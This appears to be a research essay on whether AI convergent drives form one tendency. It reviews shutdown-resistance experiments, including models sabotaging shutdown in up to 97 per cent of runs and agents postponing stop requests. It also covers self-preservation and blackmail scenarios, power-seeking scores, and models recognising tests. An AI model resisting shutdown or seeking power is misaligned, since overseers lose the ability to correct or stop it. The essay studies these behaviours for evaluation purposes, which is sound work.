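Psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and others to dislike the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer produced food, and those that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less than the others did. The two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

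The lever has to produce nothing during the test. If pressing it delivered the spoiled food, a rat could learn from that experience to stop. If no food comes, the rat can refrain from pressing only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat is acting from habit, as *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes. Long practice encourages habits, but it isn't the only influence. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever while a tone sounded. The rats formed a habit when pressing was rewarded during every tone, but when it was rewarded during only half of them, they still pressed less once the reward was devalued, even after earning more than a thousand rewards. Bouton suggests that animals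 attend less to an action once they can fully predict its reward. If AI training had a similar effect, which nobody seems to have shown, the precautions that were always rewarded in training would be the most likely to survive as habits.

*Predictive representations* (2024) links goal-directed action to "model-based" control in machine learning, in which the learner predicts where an action leads and then values that result. Such a learner stops as soon as the result loses its value. A "model-free" learner instead keeps a score for each action, which changes only with new experience. Real animals tend to respond to devaluation after moderate training and to ignore it after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models this pattern using a simulated animal that has both processes and whose food changes from a reward of 1 to a reward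 of −1.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent after training. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The second way is easier, but an agent might stop because it takes the remark as a hint to stop. The paper also cautions that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of what is going on inside it.

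To study convergent drives, an experimenter would let an agent collect credits, protect its own process and gather information for a task, then make the task worthless and see which of these activities continued. Cancelling the task is like spoiling a rat's food, while completing it is more like feeding the rat until it is full, which psychologists also use as a form of devaluation. Fullness is the weaker treatment. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that smokers who have just had a cigarette know they will want another, so it still makes sense for them to work for cigarettes. An agent that has just finished a task may likewise expect a new one.

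Eder and Dignath are also wary of calling every leftover response a habit. The animal may still like the food a little, or may be testing whether the lever really produces nothing. They add that even long training often fails to produce habits. If an agent still sought a little power after its task had ended, the same doubts would apply.

### Shutdown before and after the work is done

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the best-known experiments on unfinished work, reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. In the worst case, a model did this in 97 per cent of runs despite instructions not to interfere.

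Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were more likely to resist if the warning said they would never run again. This could reflect concern for survival itself or for the task, because a model that will never run again loses any chance to finish the problems later.

A team at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. The models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. The team rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

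| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| **Shutdown interrupts the task** | 7% |
| **Same, with advance notice to allow it** | 84% |
| **Same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority** | 100% |
| **Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced** | 100% |
| **Original instructions, shutdown comes after the answers are in** | 100% |

The team counted any other action as a failure, including looking around the file system or trying to save work, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the 93 per cent of runs counted as failures. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

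The final version comes closest to testing the models with the goal already met. It kept the original, unclear instructions but left no work to do. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance there is probably below 0.3 per cent. A drive to stay on regardless of the task should have produced some resistance, so the result counts against a strong drive of that kind in these three models. But the team threatened to wipe the model only in a version where the shutdown interrupted the task and clearly took priority. It didn't test the threat with a finished task, when a survival drive would have the least competition from other influences.

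Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. The DeepMind team then tested those prompts and found them less effective than its own, which shows that the result depends heavily on the wording. Critics also replied that a model can obey a clear order and still treat survival as useful for the maths, if it gives the order more weight. The critics seem to be right about whether survival is a means to an end. An unclear instruction explains why the model put the maths first, but the maths was still its reason for staying on.

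Gemini's written reasoning fits that interpretation. In the version with advance notice, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle, compared with 33 per cent of the failures without advance notice. So some of what looked like resistance was probably an attempt to solve the puzzle.

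### When somebody cancels the task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested something closer to devaluation, on a much larger scale. They cut off recordings of agents doing software work at various points, inserted a request to stop, and let a model respond. Seven models faced six different requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings per model, 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or kept issuing commands.

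Non-compliance was rare, at 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

One of the six requests told the agent that the team behind the task had cancelled it and would not use the agent's changes, so finishing was pointless. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three datasets, at 0.46, 1.10 and 0.29 per cent, but the next lowest rate was only 0.1 percentage points higher in two of them and 0.6 points higher in the third. The requests also differed in tone and apparent sender, so Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as purely descriptive. In a separate set of runs with no signature to check, an order from a human overseer had the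 lowest rate.

The reasons the agents gave are more informative than the ranking. A separate model labelled each non-compliant response with one reason. The published percentages imply the following counts across the three datasets, out of roughly 10,400 tests for each request.

| Request | Task comes first, nearly finished, or hurrying to finish | No reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **Task cancelled** | 6 | 33 |
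| **Order from a human overseer** | 12 | 33 |
| **Plain request to stop** | 23 | 41 |
| **Emergency elsewhere** | 44 | 47 |
| **Budget nearly spent** | 104 | 80 |
| **Scheduled shutdown** | 167 | 56 |

Agents cited their unfinished work 167 times when a scheduler told them to stop, and only 6 times when the work no longer had any use. We would expect this if they were staying on for the sake of the task. Yet agents carried on without explanation as often after a cancellation as after an order from an overseer. These unexplained cases look a little like the rat that keeps pressing, or the grid-world agent that was still drawn to a useless key. They could also be due to inattention, because a model that has just read a long series of commands may produce another one.

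Doubt about who sent the request accounts for much of the remaining non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of non-compliant responses, and in 71 per cent of those to the emergency request. But doubt can't account for all of it, because on SWE-chat 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature, although some of those agents chose to "defer" while apparently agreeing to stop.

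If survival is a means to finishing the task, resistance should also grow as the task nears its end, when a few more seconds of running are worth nearly the whole task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2 per cent in the last. No non-compliant agent in the first three tenths gave being nearly finished as its reason, and about three quarters of the agents that gave this reason were in the last three tenths. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

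The other two datasets don't show this pattern. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5 per cent just after the middle of the recording and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Much of the fall came from Qwen, which dropped from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it stopped treating the requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages, which is a poor measure of how much work had been done. Their tests also interrupt recorded work, so they can detect a rise before the finish but not the collapse that should follow once a result is final.

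### Fading, but of one drive

All of these experiments measure whether an agent accepts being stopped. They support the view that resistance to shutdown fades when the task no longer needs the agent. So does SurvAIval, where a coding agent usually accepted deletion when nothing depended on its memory. But nobody recorded whether the same agents also became less likely to seek credits, access or information, so the results can't show whether several drives fade together.

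Adding a second measurement to ShutdownMod would not be enough, because its rates, like those in SysAdmin, are so low that detecting a change would take thousands of independent tests in each condition. Permitted choices that agents make often would work better. An experimenter could offer extra credits, longer running time and wider access, each in exchange for a small deduction from the agent's score, at three moments: halfway through the task, just before the agent submits its work, and after the result has become final. If the drives are means to completing the task, the agent should give up the most points for running time just before submission, and none for anything once the result is final. If the drives are separate, the number of points it gives up for each resource should stay the same throughout.

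### Means that outlive the goal

An agent may keep seeking the means after the goal is met because training has turned the means into a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a small example to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in a state that gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching a halfway state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start.

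Suppose the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100 and reaching the goal earns 20. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that training has mistakenly attached a reward of 1 to the halfway state, because that state leads to the goal. A full round then earns about 0.21 per step under the mistaken reward, while staying halfway forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays halfway and loses 1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

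The mistake can arise from a common training method, in which developers infer a reward that would explain people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system that assumes she picks what she enjoys will conclude that she likes vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves a general version of this for cases where people compare single steps by how good a position each one leads to, but the system assumes they care only about the immediate reward. With enough data, the reward it learns for each state equals that state's whole future value, apart from a constant. The learned reward therefore makes useful states desirable in themselves, much as curiosity has become for people.

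Such an agent would fail the fading test without having any habits, because it plans well for a goal that its makers did not intend and that remains unmet when theirs is achieved. If the agent learned to get credits with one command, the experimenter can distinguish this from habit by moving the credits to another command and telling the agent. An agent that is pursuing credits will switch, while one acting from habit will keep using the old command.

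An agent may be left with one drive or several after its goal is met, depending on what its training rewarded. Separate bonuses for staying on and for saving resources would leave it with independent drives. In the case covered by the proof, the agent has instead absorbed a single score for how good each position was for the original goal, and survival, money and information all count towards that score. Its drives would outlast the goal together, and having plenty of money, for example, could still change how much it wanted information. Persistence after the goal is met therefore points to independent drives only if satisfying one of them leaves the others as strong as before.

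## Whether agents strong in one drive are strong in the others

Testing whether satisfying one drive weakens the others requires an experiment on a single agent. Scoring many agents and comparing them is easier. If the convergent drives are all one tendency to gain power, and some agents have more of it than others, the agents that protect themselves most should also gather the most resources and guard their goals most closely.

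The usual measure is the correlation between agents' scores on two drives. It is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The scores have to reflect propensity, meaning how often an agent chooses a kind of behaviour, rather than whether it can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion. Conversely, an agent that can't find the script that will shut it down may seem to have no drive to survive, even if it has one.

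### One factor behind four drives

The psychologist Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that a single general intelligence underlies performance on many different mental tasks, and that skills specific to each task explain the rest. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) traces a standard statistical test back to this theory, and the test works just as well for drives. Put each drive's scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that

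score = λ × F + e.

F is the factor, an unobserved quantity that differs from agent to agent. The loading λ is the correlation between the score for a drive and the factor, and e is whatever affects that drive alone. If nothing else links the drives, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings.

Suppose the loadings on the factor are 0.8 for survival, 0.7 for resources, 0.6 for information and 0.5 for goal preservation. The factor then accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in survival scores (0.8 squared) and 25 per cent of the variation in goal preservation scores. The six correlations between the four drives can be grouped into three pairs, each involving all four drives.

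| One pair | Correlation | Opposite pair | Correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival, resources** | 0.56 | Information, goal preservation | 0.30 | 0.168 |
| **Survival, information** | 0.48 | Resources, goal preservation | 0.35 | 0.168 |
| **Survival, goal preservation** | 0.40 | Resources, information | 0.42 | 0.168 |

The products are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings. Statisticians call the difference between two such products a tetrad, so every tetrad is zero under the one-factor model.

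This is a sharper test than checking that the drives correlate positively. Suppose survival and resources depend on one factor, information and goal preservation depend on another, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The correlations within each pair stay at 0.56 and 0.30, but the other four halve, to 0.24, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.175. All six are still positive, so somebody who looked only at the signs would report a single tendency, but the products are now 0.168, 0.042 and 0.042.

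Vanishing tetrads don't prove that there is one factor, however. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), they also vanish if three of the scores share one cause and the fourth has a different one, regardless of how the two causes are related. Goal preservation, the drive that the measures of power leave out, could easily be that fourth score. An experimenter can test for this by measuring goal preservation in two different ways. If it has its own cause, the tetrads for those two measures and two other drives won't all vanish.

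*Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) explains that correlations must meet conditions beyond vanishing tetrads to establish a single factor, though Spearman and others once thought vanishing tetrads were enough. For example, the six correlations 0.72, 0.60, 0.48, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 among four scores can be paired to give three equal products of 0.144. But a single factor could produce these correlations only if one score had a loading of 1.2, which is impossible because a loading here is the correlation between a score and the factor, and no correlation can exceed 1.

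Even a set of correlations that meets every condition may come from many causes. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose training leaves each agent with 100 small, unconnected habits of varying strength, and each drive depends on a random selection of them: 64 for survival, 49 for resources, 36 for information and 25 for goal preservation. Two drives correlate only because some habits affect both. On average, that overlap produces exactly the six correlations in the table, although no agent has a general tendency. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) makes the general point that a factor has only statistical meaning as long as the only evidence for it is the data it was fitted to.

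The test also needs well over a hundred unrelated models to reliably tell the one-factor example from the two-factor one. With 24 models, a true correlation of 0.30 could easily come out at −0.1 or 0.6, and each tetrad combines four such estimates. And the equality assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the factor, which can't be right for models that almost never misbehave, since a rate can't fall below zero.

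### A general factor in 24 models

The largest study of this kind, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, privacy, resistance to manipulation and several convergent drives. The scenarios put a model under pressure, often over several turns, with conflicting instructions or simulated tools. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 for exemplary behaviour.

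Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3 per cent were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54. Petrova and Burden ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation. The first component captured 60.2 per cent of the variation, or about 22 behaviours' worth, and the second captured 7.8 per cent. Random data would rarely produce a component that captured more than 5.3 behaviours' worth. Petrova and Burden compare this general alignment factor to Spearman's general intelligence.

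They also report a very high internal consistency, 0.978 on a scale that tops out at 1 (Cronbach's alpha), and argue that so many indicators pointing the same way make the structure robust. The indicators are close to being one number, though. For 37 scores with a mean correlation of 0.54, alpha is

37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) ≈ 0.978

whatever the pattern among the correlations. If every correlation were exactly 0.54, the first component would capture about 55 per cent of the variation. A principal component is in any case a summary of scores, and one will emerge whether or not a single factor caused them. Checking for a cause would mean comparing products of correlations, as in the table above, and 24 models are too few.

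Only a handful of the 37 behaviours have much to do with convergent drives. Their loadings on the first component vary a good deal.

| Behaviour | What a high score is for | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal stability** | Keeping its objectives under pressure | 0.894 |
| **Power-seeking** | Not seeking inappropriate influence or resources | 0.737 |
| **Self-preferential bias** | Avoiding bias towards its own continuation | 0.496 |
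| **Corrigibility** | Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 |
| **Self-preservation** | Responding appropriately to shutdown or modification | −0.113 |

Goal stability probably measures something more ordinary than the convergent drive to preserve goals. It correlates most strongly (0.928) with avoiding pressure tactics on users, which suggests that a high score reflects steadiness in difficult conversations. High scores count as good behaviour, and the models that held on to their objectives most firmly generally sought the least power. If goal stability did measure the convergent drive, this would be a negative relation between two drives that should rise together under the unified account.

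The first component also covers behaviors other than power-seeking. Resistance to flattering the user (0.885) and protecting private data (0.809) both have higher loadings than power-seeking. A general tendency to gain power would not explain why models that don't acquire extra resources also tell people unwelcome truths about their business plans, but careful safety training could explain both behaviors.

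### How Petrova and Burden scored self-preservation

Self-preservation is the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading, and it covers shutdown, so it bears directly on whether the drives go together. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring rules, a high score means less self-preservation. In their example, a person asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model that clearly supports keeping it scores 5. The negative loading therefore means that models with better general scores were, if anything, slightly more self-preserving. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as meaning that these models are less self-preserving.

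The loading of −0.113 is too small to support either reading. It means that the general component accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in self-preservation scores, compared with 54 per cent for power-seeking. The five lowest correlations in the study all involve self-preservation, but they range only from −0.26 to −0.21. With 24 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.40 or below about −0.40.

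The two loadings imply a correlation of about −0.08 between self-preservation and power-seeking. The two therefore do not seem to have a strong positive relation, which is a problem for the view that they are expressions of a single tendency.

Poor measurement might account for some of this, because noise in a test pulls its correlations towards zero. A test's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities 0.3 and 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.31. The five behaviours in the corrigibility group, which includes self-preservation, share 103 scenarios, or about 20 each, and the models' average scores for that group lie within 0.8 points of one another. When nearly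 every model does well, there is little real difference between them that could correlate with other scores.

It is also unclear whether the test measures a wish to survive. Asking a model about its kill switch elicits an opinion, and a model loses points under the scoring rules if it suggests a softer alternative. A model that weighs the question carefully could therefore score worse without any wish to survive. Self-preferential bias, which sounds like nearly the same trait, loads at 0.496.

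### Twenty-four models from nine developers

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviours and that the structure may not be stable. The models are also related, because six of the nine developers contributed three or four each, and models from the same developer share data, methods and often staff. A calculation from the published overall scores attributes about 85 per cent of the variation among the models to differences between developers. Sorting the 24 models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 35 per cent on average. For many purposes, the sample is closer to nine independent cases than to 24.

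The three Anthropic models average about 4.5 out of 5 and the three Mistral models about 3.0, which looks more like a difference between the two companies' training than between individual models' tendencies to seek power. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could be an artefact of developers applying similar training to every kind of behaviour.

General capability also correlated with the general component, at 0.72 across the 19 models that had a capability index, so the two share about 52 per cent of their variation. If capability affects each behaviour only through the general component, comparing equally capable models would lower the mean correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.36, which leaves much of it unexplained by capability.

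A single AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded everything, and a model's manner may have raised its scores across all the scenarios. Petrova and Burden checked the judge's grading. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 transcripts. It agreed fairly well with judges from OpenAI and Google about which responses were better, and it showed almost no favouritism towards Claude models. But it often disagreed with people about why a response had failed, which matters in a study that sorts failures into 37 kinds. If a judge marks a model down for general shiftiness in a scenario about power, the general component will look stronger and the specific drive weaker.

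### Preferences for power and for keeping one's values

Other researchers have measured more than one drive in the same models, and their results look less like a single factor. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes from a list of 500 they preferred. They used each model's answers to fit a utility to each outcome. They also labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and checked how closely each model's utilities followed those labels.

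Mazeika and colleagues found that models at every level of capability moderately liked non-coercive power. Larger, more capable models liked coercive power less than smaller ones did, and mostly disliked it. The researchers also tested models' attachment to their present values by asking about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals, particularly of strong preferences.

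So from weaker to stronger models, one kind of power-seeking stays level and another declines, while goal preservation grows. A single factor with positive loadings couldn't easily produce this pattern if capability acted only through that factor, because all the drives would then move in the same direction. The results fit better with separate subgoals or dispositions, or with training that discourages violence specifically.

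This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the models only stated preferences between sentences such as "You receive a pet parrot", with nothing at stake. The measure of attachment to values is the correlation between how severe a reversal of the model's values would be and how low the model ranks it. Small models have noisier preferences, which would push that correlation towards zero even if their attachment were just as strong, so part of the apparent growth in attachment may be growth in consistency. The larger models' utilities also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, the larger models are again not independent cases.

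### Rates of self-preservation and self-favouring

Published rates for single behaviours allow a rougher comparison. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates test scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies, and reports tests of four behaviours in 16 models. Two of these, self-preservation and a bias towards oneself when acting as a neutral judge, bear on the question. The other two were going along with users' delusions and carrying out sabotage when instructed to. Only self-preservation is a convergent drive in the usual sense.

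The rates that Anthropic published suggest a common factor at the extremes. DeepSeek V3 showed each of the four behaviours (encouraging delusions, sabotage, self-preservation and favouring itself as a judge) in 70 to 91 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never encouraged delusions or committed sabotage, and it protected itself in only 10 per cent of runs, but it favoured itself as a judge in 43 per cent. Most of the GPT models ranged from 15 to 67 per cent on self-preservation but only from 53 to 61 per cent on self-favouring, so within that family a model's rate on one is of little use for predicting its rate on the other. Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged delusions in 2 per cent of runs but showed the other three behaviours in 42 to 74 per cent.

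Each rate comes from three sets of 100 runs, enough to estimate a model's rate on this test to within about 6 percentage points. Comparisons between models are much less certain, for the same reasons as before. Successive models from one company can also differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 protected itself in 85 per cent of runs, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 10 per cent. The rate fell from 87 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A tendency that can nearly vanish in one generation is evidently easy for developers to change or for models to hide. Gupta and colleagues found that the three Claude 4.5 models and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of knowing that they were in a test. Recognising tests could lower all of a model's scores at once, which could make the scores correlate even if the drives were independent.

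These rates also raise the question of whether "self-preservation" is a single trait. Gemini 3 Pro appears to show almost none of it here, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest rate of any model in SurvAIval. Zhang and colleagues also found that rates in SurvAIval varied widely with the type of decision. The two Gemini results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different versions. Still, two tests of the same drive should give more similar rankings of models than tests of different drives do, and researchers would need to establish this before reading much into correlations between drives.

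The test scenarios themselves may make scores on different drives agree. Gupta and colleagues gave their tool an example of self-preservation, a blackmail transcript from an experiment in which models faced replacement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* criticises that experiment because it left the model only a harmful way to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving a puzzle. If tests of several drives all use such a crisis, a model that readily takes the only available option will score high on every drive.

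### Combined scores

Some studies measure several drives separately and then merge them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for five "misaligned motives": self-preservation, power-seeking, curiosity beyond the assigned task, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. It averaged these into one motive score and multiplied that by scores for dangerous capability and for evading monitoring. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models went wrong in 400 longer test cases. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether the five motives are one tendency or several, because a combined score can predict well in either case.

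Huang and colleagues' results for individual scenarios are more relevant to this question, because each scenario draws on one motive, one capability and one form of evasion. For two models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, a score built from the matching motive, capability and form of evasion correlated at about 0.8 with failure rates across 20 scenarios. This correlation may be due to capability and evasion, which vary between scenarios along with motive. If it were due to motive alone, it would suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking provide different information about the same model.

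A similar problem affects InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and others, 2025). The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson gave all 76 tasks to one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The share of responses showing instrumental reasoning was 25 per cent after training on example answers. It rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 per cent by the end.

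Comparing stages of one model is attractive because the developer, architecture and underlying training data stay the same. If evading shutdown, copying and hacking all rose and fell together, something in training must have caused it. But Alparslan and colleagues report only the overall rate, and their task counts suggest that the change was uneven. Between the first stage and the peak, 22 tasks began to elicit instrumental reasoning, while 6 of the 19 that had elicited it at the first stage stopped doing so. Some of this is surely noise, since the two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses at the peak. Breaking the results down by group would leave about 13 tasks in each, so one changed answer would move a group's rate by about 8 percentage points.

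*Instrumental Choices* has the opposite problem, because it found too little misbehaviour to correlate. Most of the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded came from two Gemini models and three tasks, so any correlation across the ten models would mostly reflect how those two differ from the other eight.

### Why strong correlations would not settle it

Even if good data from 200 unrelated models showed that the drives correlated strongly, with vanishing tetrads, the subgoal-list account could explain the result, because agents differ in how well and how far ahead they plan. Suppose that guarding its plug, hiring a tutor and studying opponents would take a chess robot effort worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of a win respectively, and that each adds 0.1 of a win to every later game. A robot that looks two games ahead expects a return of 0.2 from each and does none of them. One that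 looks ten games ahead expects a return of 1.0 from each and does all three. In a population of robots with different horizons, the three drives would correlate even though every robot worked from a list of separate subgoals.

There is some evidence that better planning strengthens several drives together. Huang and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised both the capability and the combined motive score of three Qwen models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more consistently valued intermediate situations by the outcomes they led to, as a better planner would. But in the same study, the models' preference for non-coercive power did not grow with capability, so better planning evidently doesn't strengthen every drive in every setting. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, more reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4 less biased towards itself, largely because it more often identified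 the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

A shared cause, such as a general refusal mechanism, could produce the same correlations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed which harmful requests models refused and found one dominant factor across very different kinds of harm, which it attributes to a shared refusal mechanism. It cites separate work that traced refusal to a single direction in models' internal activity. A model with a strong refusal mechanism might decline both to grab credits and to sabotage its shutdown because both resemble things it has learned to refuse. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave much more widely, would be a shared cause with the opposite effect.

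If a strong general factor had a probability of 0.8 under the unified account and 0.7 under the subgoal list, finding one would multiply the odds favoring the unified account over the subgoal list by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. It would be stronger evidence against independent drives with no shared cause, because those should correlate only by chance.

Correlations between drives would be more informative if researchers also measured a behaviour unrelated to power, such as protecting privacy. If safety training is the common cause, self-preservation and resource acquisition should correlate with protecting privacy about as strongly as with each other. If power or planning is the cause, the drives should still correlate among models that are equally good at protecting privacy. Petrova and Burden's scores include the data needed for this comparison, but the loadings for self-preservation and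 power-seeking are discouraging so far.

To distinguish the unified account from the subgoal list, we again need scenarios in which extra power doesn't help with the task. If agents follow a general measure of power, the scenarios that offer more power should have higher loadings even when that power is useless for the task.

### Why weak correlations would not settle it either

The correlations could be near zero even if the unified account is true, because the account is compatible with every agent having an equally strong tendency to gain power. The scores would then differ only through chance and local circumstances.

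Different circumstances can even make two drives negatively correlated when both come from the same desire for power. Suppose one group of robots works in a building with exposed plugs and plenty of credits, and another in a building with locked plugs and no credits. All of them want general power equally, and each goes after what it lacks. The first group guards its plugs and the second asks for credits, so guarding plugs and asking for credits are strongly negatively correlated across the two buildings. Laboratory tests remove the most obvious differences in circumstances by giving every model the same scenario, but the models still differ in what they notice. One may find the shutdown script and miss the spare credits, and another may do the reverse.

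The near-zero relation between self-preservation and power-seeking in Petrova and Burden's study is therefore only mild evidence against a single tendency. The evidence would be stronger if two tests of each drive agreed with each other, and if every model had equally visible chances to pursue both drives in the scenarios.

### From differences between agents to the inside of one

Drives that are correlated across agents may not be related in the same way within any one agent. Suppose three robots spend, on average, 10, 30 and 50 minutes a day guarding their plugs, and 20, 40 and 60 minutes earning money. Guarding and earning are perfectly correlated across the robots, perhaps because their makers trained them with different amounts of care. But within each robot, every extra minute of guarding may leave one minute less for earning, which would make the two perfectly negatively correlated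 from day to day.

The reverse can also happen. Every agent might have a single mechanism that raises and lowers all its drives together as its prospects change, while differences in training make agents' average scores vary so much that the drives don't correlate across agents. Data like Petrova and Burden's, with one average per model for each behaviour, can't distinguish these cases, even with more models. That would require measuring several drives repeatedly in the same agent as something about the agent or its situation changes.

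## What happens to the other drives when one thing is changed

An experimenter can test whether one drive affects another by changing the first in an agent and measuring the second. Suppose plug-guarding and collecting credits correlate across robots only because the robots' makers trained them with different amounts of care. Halving plug-guarding in one robot, and changing nothing else, should then leave its drive to collect credits the same. If that drive depends on plug-guarding, it should change too. Comparing an agent with an altered version of itself also removes the differences between developers that made Petrova and Burden's general factor hard to interpret.

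It is difficult to change only one thing. An experimenter can edit one sentence of an instruction, but training adjusts millions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can list all the effects.

### Three changes and four accounts

Suppose the chess robot's tournament bans tutors, so money can't help it win. The subgoal-list account predicts that the robot will stop collecting money but still guard its plug and study its opponents. The unified account also predicts less interest in money, but some may remain if the robot uses general power as a rough guide. If the drive to collect money is independent, it stays the same. The shared-cause account makes no prediction, because the robot's training and character haven't changed.

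Suppose the robot's makers train it to stop guarding its plug. If its drives are independent, nothing else changes. On the subgoal account, another drive changes only if its value depended on survival, so the robot might save less money for a tutor because it may be shut down before it can hire one. On the unified account, every drive weakens if training weakened the tendency to seek power. If training only discouraged this one way of keeping power, the robot may put more effort into copying itself. Because the unified account fits either outcome, neither is a strong test of it unless the experimenter finds out which kind of change the training made, for example by threatening the robot in a way that doesn't involve a plug.

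The makers might change the robot's general character by training it on stories about a spiteful machine. If the shared-cause account is right, this should strengthen all the drives, as well as faults that bring no power, such as insulting people or getting trivia wrong on purpose.

| | One means becomes useless | Training removes one drive | General character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified account** | That drive weakens, perhaps not to zero | All weaken, or others replace it | Drives move together, other faults need not |
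| **Subgoal list** | Only that drive disappears | Others change if their usefulness does | Drives follow the new character's goals |
| **Independent drives** | No change | Only that drive weakens | No common pattern |
| **Shared cause** | No prediction | Drives and other faults weaken, if training reached the cause | Drives and other faults move together |

Without a measurement of some behaviour that brings no power, the first and last rows look the same in the last two columns.

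### Twelve features of the situation

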